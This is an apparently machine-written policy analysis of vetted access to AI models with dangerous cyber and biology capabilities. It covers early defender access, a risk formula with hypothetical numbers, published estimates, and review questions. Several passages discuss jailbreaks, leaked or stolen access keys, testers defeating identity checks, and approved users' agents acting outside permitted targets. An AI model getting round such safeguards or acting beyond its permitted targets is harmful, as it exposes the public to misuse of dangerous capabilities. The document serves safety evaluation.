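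The head start can also repeat. Each time a company gives approved defenders a stronger model, they have another few months to find flaws that earlier models missed. An organisation that fixes flaws within weeks can benefit every time, but one that needs a year will still be fixing the last batch of flaws when attackers get the model that found them.

### Organisations outside the programme

Anthropic expected that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. If 200,000 need them, the roughly 200 partners it had chosen by June were one in a thousand. Many others outside Glasswing benefit indirectly, because a repair to a major operating system protects the people who use it. Anthropic estimated that for most of the June partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people.

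But repairs also create work and some danger for organisations without early access. Attackers can learn from a patch which flaw it fixes, then attack organisations that have not installed it. Epoch AI counted 2,500 severe flaws in July, or about 80 a day. A large bank has staff to decide which of those matter and test the patches, while a small hospital may have one overworked technician. A faster supply of patches can therefore leave the hospital with more publicly known flaws that it has not yet fixed.

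Wider access could reduce this disadvantage. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes public models with cautious filters that "block most cyber work", so defenders outside the programme also lose some legitimate help. Since October, regional hospitals and town utilities have been able to apply for Defense Access. Todd reports that in a test of complex attacks, Anthropic's filters stopped 46 of 50 attempts with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access, where the model completed 34. On this evidence, Anthropic could admit many more defenders without giving them the model's full attacking ability. However, the extra users could still find flaws, and a criminal among them could exploit what they found.

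In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks, but this does not show whether the head start helped. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. The rise could have happened without a restricted model leaking, since many attackers were apparently doing well enough with open models and resold access.

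The rise also doesn't prove that Glasswing failed. Attacks might have increased more without it, and victims may have become better at recognising AI-assisted attacks and more willing to report them.

### What a fair test would compare

A fair test would follow organisations with and without access and compare how quickly each group repaired severe flaws, how widely people installed the repairs, and how often attackers got in. Simply comparing Glasswing's members with everyone else would be misleading. Anthropic chose the members because they run important systems, which probably attract more attackers, and many members already had strong security teams.

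Analysts could compare the partners admitted in April with those admitted in June to see whether the first group's repair rate rose earlier. It would be better if Anthropic randomized the order in which it admitted applicants from the Red Team Access waiting list after they passed its checks, so that those still waiting formed a comparison group. Anthropic would have to let urgent cases skip the queue and leave them out of the analysis.

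Counting attacks would be harder than counting repairs. Suppose 5% of organisations suffer a serious break-in each year, and access halves that rate. There would be about five break-ins a year among 200 organisations with access and ten among 200 without it, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Organisations with better tools might also notice more of the attacks against them, and so appear less safe. Independent testers could avoid this problem by trying to break into organisations in both groups without being told which had access. The results should separate break-ins through software flaws from those through stolen passwords, since better patching can prevent only the first kind.

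Shared software complicates the comparison, because a patch that one group writes also protects the other. Researchers could therefore compare products as well as organisations, by scanning some programs with the restricted model months before others and counting the flaws attackers later used in each. They should give a third set the same staff and money as the first, but only public models. Any difference between those two sets would then be due to the restricted model rather than the extra effort.

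## A worked estimate of how much vetting changes the risk

The effect of vetting depends mainly on how many people can use a dangerous capability, how many of them want to commit mass murder, and how often those people would succeed. For each group of users, the expected number of deliberate attacks a year is:

users × share who intend mass harm × chance that such a user succeeds

Adding up the groups gives the risk from people with proper access. Outsiders who get in through a leak or a stolen key add:

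yearly chance of a leak × outsiders who get in × share who intend mass harm × chance that such a person succeeds

Accidents need a separate calculation, because they depend on how much hazardous work people do and not on what they intend.

### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a company openly releases a model that could help with a biological attack, and 10 million people use it. One in a million of them, or ten people, intends mass harm, and each has a 0.1% chance a year of succeeding. That gives 0.01 attacks a year, or one a century.

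Now suppose the company gives the model only to 10,000 approved users. The vetting doesn't screen for intent, so one in a million still intends mass harm. Approved users are skilled, so anyone among them who intends harm has a 5% chance of success. That gives 0.0005 attacks a year, a twentieth of the figure for open release. The risk is lower because the group is a thousand times smaller, while its members are only fifty times as likely to succeed.

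There is also a 20% chance each year that 1,000 outsiders get access. People who seek out a restricted model are more likely to be dangerous than the average user, so suppose that one in 100 of them intends mass harm and that each of those has a 0.1% chance of success. This adds an expected 0.002 attacks a year.

| Policy | Public | Approved users | Leak | Attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
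| Vetted access only | – | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.0025 |
| General release with filters | 0.001 | – | – | 0.001 |
| Filters for the public, plus a vetted tier without them | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.0035 |

In this example, vetted access carries a quarter of the risk of open release. Leaks cause four-fifths of the remaining risk, so even perfect vetting would remove only a fifth of it.

The result changes if the alternative is a general release with filters that stop 90% of attacks. That policy leads to an estimated 0.001 attacks a year, and adding a vetted tier without filters raises the total to 0.0035. The company then has to show that the tier's benefits are worth the extra risk.

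*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses 2.5 million deaths as its central figure for an epidemic started by a lone attacker. If each successful attack killed that many people, the vetted tier would cause an average of 6,250 deaths a year, nearly all in rare catastrophes. To offset these deaths, the 10,000 approved users would have to save more than one life a year for every two users. Lives saved by faster work on ordinary medicines would count, so the target is not absurd, but nobody has shown that any programme meets it.

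A vetted tier has the indirect benefit of allowing stricter filters for everyone else, but that would not offset the 0.0025 attacks a year the tier adds here, because even perfect public filters would prevent only 0.001. If the yearly chance of a leak were 2%, the tier would add only 0.0007, which the company could offset by improving the public filters to stop 97% of attacks.

### Which inputs change the answer

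The table below changes one input at a time and gives the value at which vetted access alone would be as risky as each alternative.

| Input | Value in the example | Equals open release at | Equals filtered release at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved users | 10,000 | 160,000 | No value |
| Approved users who intend harm | 1 in a million | 16 in a million | No value |
| Their chance of success | 5% | 80% | No value |
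| Yearly chance of a leak | 20% | 95% | 5% |
| Outsiders who get in | 1,000 | 4,750 | 250 |
| Outsiders who intend harm | 1 in 100 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 400 |
| Their chance of success | 0.1% | 0.475% | 0.025% |
| Attacks that public filters stop | 90% | Not relevant | 75% |

In this estimate, filtered release is safer than vetted access because leaks alone cause more attacks than filtered release does. Knowing more about the approved users could not change that. Vetted access would be safer if the chance of a leak were below 5%, or if the filters stopped fewer than 75% of attacks.

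The advantage of vetted access over open release is more robust than the table suggests. For deliberate attacks with the same model, vetted access cannot be worse, because anyone who could misuse it could also misuse an open model. Assuming that more approved users intend harm therefore raises the estimated risk of open release too. If 16 in a million approved users intended harm, open release would lead to about 0.0175 attacks a year and vetted access to 0.01. The size of the advantage is still uncertain.

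Leaks limit that advantage. The 1,000 outsiders in the example include ten would-be attackers, as many as among the open model's 10 million users. The leak therefore carries the same risk as a 20% chance of open release, so vetting could cut the risk at most fivefold, even if every approved user were harmless.

The formula also leaves out how long a leak lasts. If outsiders lost access after three months, and their risk fell in proportion, leaks would cause 0.0005 attacks a year, the same number as approved users would cause. If outsiders lost access after two weeks, the figure would be about 0.00008. This adjustment suits biology better than cybersecurity, where a few hours of access can be enough for an attack.

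Nobody can undo a leak of the model's files. If the files had a 20% chance of leaking each year, they would have a 67% chance of leaking within five years. If we count each year from the leak onwards as a year of open release, the expected number of attacks over the five years would be about 0.026 with vetted access, compared with 0.05 with open release. The risk of a leak therefore reduces the advantage of vetted access from fourfold to twofold.

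Changing one input at a time can also miss the worst cases. Righetti tested what would happen if science graduates became more capable or more willing to attack. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when the graduates' chance of building a virus was raised to 10%, and below 33,000 when the share intending to attack was raised to one in a million. With both changes, they exceeded 100,000. The two could well rise together, because an attack that looks easier may attract more people.

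### What the evidence says about the inputs

A company can count its approved users, but most of the other inputs are guesses. For this reason, Anthropic avoided putting numbers on its safety case, writing that the risk of AI helping people make such weapons "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics".

That is a good objection to the totals but a weaker one to the comparisons. If everyone's chance of success were a tenth of the example's figure, all four policies would carry a tenth of the risk, and vetted access would still carry a quarter of the risk of open release. The benefits would not shrink, though, so the absolute numbers still matter when a company decides whether a vetted tier is worthwhile.

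Intent is the hardest input to estimate. Righetti's central estimate of intent among people with doctorates in laboratory biology is 0.3 in a million a year, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 3. The central estimate for science and engineering graduates is ten times lower. Righetti compared epidemic terrorism with rare kinds of violence, such as attempts to assassinate US presidents, of which there have been about 32 in 400 million person-years. Some forecasters Righetti consulted gave estimates as high as 100 in a million, which Righetti thought unreasonable.

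The record of vetted scientists doesn't narrow the estimate much, because it is compatible with a rate of up to 15 attacks per million person-years. The clean record that Anthropic reported for its Mythos models is even weaker evidence. If one approved user in a million intended mass harm each year, a programme with 10,000 users would contain such a person about once a century, so we should expect a clean first year whether or not the vetting works.

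Evidence on success is a little better. Righetti puts the chance of building a virus at about 20% for people with biology doctorates and 1% for science graduates, a twentyfold gap compared with the fiftyfold gap in the example. Hong and colleagues tested novices on part of this work and found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. AI increased the estimated risk in seven of them, but it did not consistently help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, or the reverse. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

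The 20% chance of a leak is within the wide range of past experience. Microsoft's programme has had one confirmed leak in 18 years, or about 6% a year, while outsiders got access to Mythos Preview on its first day. Nobody knows how many outsiders a typical leak would let in, or how many of them would want to kill anyone.

The accident term has the same structure:

hazardous projects × chance that one goes out of control × chance that this causes mass harm

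In the UK AI Security Institute's test, the middle factor was about 8%, though that exercise was unusually hard. If vetted access led three more laboratories to enhance dangerous influenza viruses, that would add 0.0003 to 0.003 accidental pandemics a year, based on Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate. The upper figure exceeds the example's total risk from deliberate attacks through vetted access, so a safety case that leaves out accidents could miss more than half the risk.

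### How published estimates compare

Righetti's model of lone attackers is the closest published match to the formula above. It covers people who could afford the equipment to build a known virus: about 150,000 with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others. For each group, Righetti multiplied the number of people by their chance of building the virus, their chance of getting past practical obstacles such as DNA screening, and the share who would try in a given year. In the model, a released virus has a 20% chance of starting an epidemic.

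The resulting chance of such an epidemic is 0.15% a year without further help from AI. It rises to about 1% if, with no safeguards in place, AI lets an extra 10% of science graduates build an influenza virus and helps them plan an attack. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were 0.1% and 0.6%. Righetti's own range for the 1% figure is very wide, from 0.15% to nearly 13%.

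Righetti did not model vetted access, but the central figures allow a rough calculation. People with biology doctorates account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI. That share falls to a fifth if everyone gets the AI, because the other groups are much larger and gain more from it. Giving the AI to everyone would add about 0.97 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. Giving it only to the 150,000 people with biology doctorates would add 0.12 points, an eighth as much.

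A 20% chance of a leak to everyone else would add another 0.17 points, so vetting would reduce the added risk about threefold. Leaks again add more risk than insiders do, though by less than in the illustrative example. A real programme would admit far fewer people, which would further reduce the insiders' share.

These figures include only the risk that AI adds, while the illustrative example includes every attack by someone with access, even attacks that would have succeeded without AI. The example therefore overstates the risk of giving people access, especially approved experts. In Righetti's model, AI doubles the chance that someone with a biology doctorate could build a virus, so half of that person's risk would exist without AI. AI raises a science graduate's chance elevenfold, so it accounts for nearly all of the graduate's risk.

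*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) also estimates added risk, but focuses on how much safeguards slow an attacker down. Its hypothetical developer pays testers to get harmful answers out of a protected model and records how long this takes. The developer adds that time to the time a novice would need with an unprotected model. Fewer novices will persist for the longer period, so fewer attacks succeed. The yearly risk is the number of attempts multiplied by the damage from a successful attack and by the average chance of success, given how long people are willing to try. Subtracting the risk without the AI gives the uplift.

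Righetti estimates that, of the would-be attackers who put in at least a month, about 32% would continue for three months and 16% for six. If safeguards increased the time an attack took from three months to six, they would therefore stop about half of the people who would otherwise have finished.

If a company switches off its filters for an approved user, neither that user nor someone who has stolen the user's key spends any time getting past them. In Clymer and colleagues' model, both would be as dangerous as if the safeguards did not exist. The example safety case avoids this problem by covering only novices, who have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and by assuming that the AI cannot raise the risk in any other way. A company with a tier for experts could not make that assumption, so it would have to estimate the risk from experts separately and measure how long it takes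 to obtain a false approval or a stolen key.

Clymer and colleagues also require the developer to fix a failing safeguard within a month. In one of their simulations, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit after a method of defeating all the safeguards appeared, so a month was fast enough. They call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs, and say the argument is hard to make where a few requests could do great harm.

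The most optimistic figures for vetted access in cybersecurity come from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which estimates how much extra cybercrime a model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause each year under different kinds of release.

| Release | Extra harm a year |
|---|---|
| Model files open to all | $136 billion |
| Public access to a hosted model | $68 billion |
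| Public access with safety filters | $39 billion |
| Vetted access | $0.3 billion |

In this table, vetted access is about 200 times safer than public access, while in the illustrative example it is four times safer than open release. Much of the difference comes from assumptions about leaks. Anterola and colleagues assumed that vetting would cut the harm from the least skilled attackers to a thousandth of its level under public access, which leaves almost no room for leaks. They call their values for each kind of release "uncited author priors", meaning their own starting guesses.

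To keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year, vetting would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. A leak equivalent to a 2% chance of public access would exceed that limit on its own. On their figures, filters remove only about 40% of the harm, well below the 75% needed to make filtered release as safe as vetted access in the example. Vetted access is therefore safer than filtered release on their figures, whereas filtered release was safer in the example.

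Anterola and colleagues left out the benefits of AI for defenders, so their figures overstate the net harm from every kind of release. They applied the same approach to biology but concluded that there was too little evidence for a numerical estimate.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can use the formula to check whether a safety case that relies on vetted users covers every route to harm and whether its conclusion depends on something nobody has measured.

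1. **Who has access without the usual safeguards?** The count should include more than the approved customers. The Next Web reported on the 50,000 contractors who worked without biology filters, and Anthropic also lets outside cyber evaluators and some early partners use models with reduced safeguards. Even if these people are harmless, each account is one more that somebody could steal.
2. **What is the alternative?** A company that shows only that vetted access is safer than open release has met an easy standard. If it already offers a filtered model to the public, it should estimate how much risk the vetted tier adds to that.
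3. **How much time and money does it take to get in?** Clymer and colleagues suggest that a separate team of testers try to get round identity checks, with experts estimating the effect of illegal methods that testers cannot use. The same team could submit false applications and try to obtain keys from consenting customers.
4. **How many requests would an expert need?** Anthropic's 2025 safety case concentrated on non-experts who need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it conceded that protection was weaker where a little guidance would do. An approved specialist may need only one missing step, which leaves reviewers much less to notice.
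5. **How quickly would the company find and close a misused account?** Anthropic can often adjust its filters within one to ten days of discovering a jailbreak, but that does nothing about an account that has no filters. The company should measure its response time in drills and compare it with the shortest time in which a user could do serious harm.
6. **Could a single failure defeat several safeguards?** The theft of an account that is exempt from both filters and data retention would defeat blocking and monitoring together, so the safety case should not multiply their failure rates as if they were independent.
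7. **What is the accident rate?** The company should report how often approved users' agents act outside their permitted targets, and should ask biology users whether access has led them to start more hazardous experiments.
8. **What would approved users lose with a narrower exemption?** Much of the benefit may come from a few kinds of request. If so, the company could keep the other filters on and lose little.
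9. **Which result would make the company close the tier?** It should name the result before launch, such as a certain share of false applications succeeding or a stolen key going unnoticed for a certain number of days. Otherwise it can explain away each bad result after the fact.
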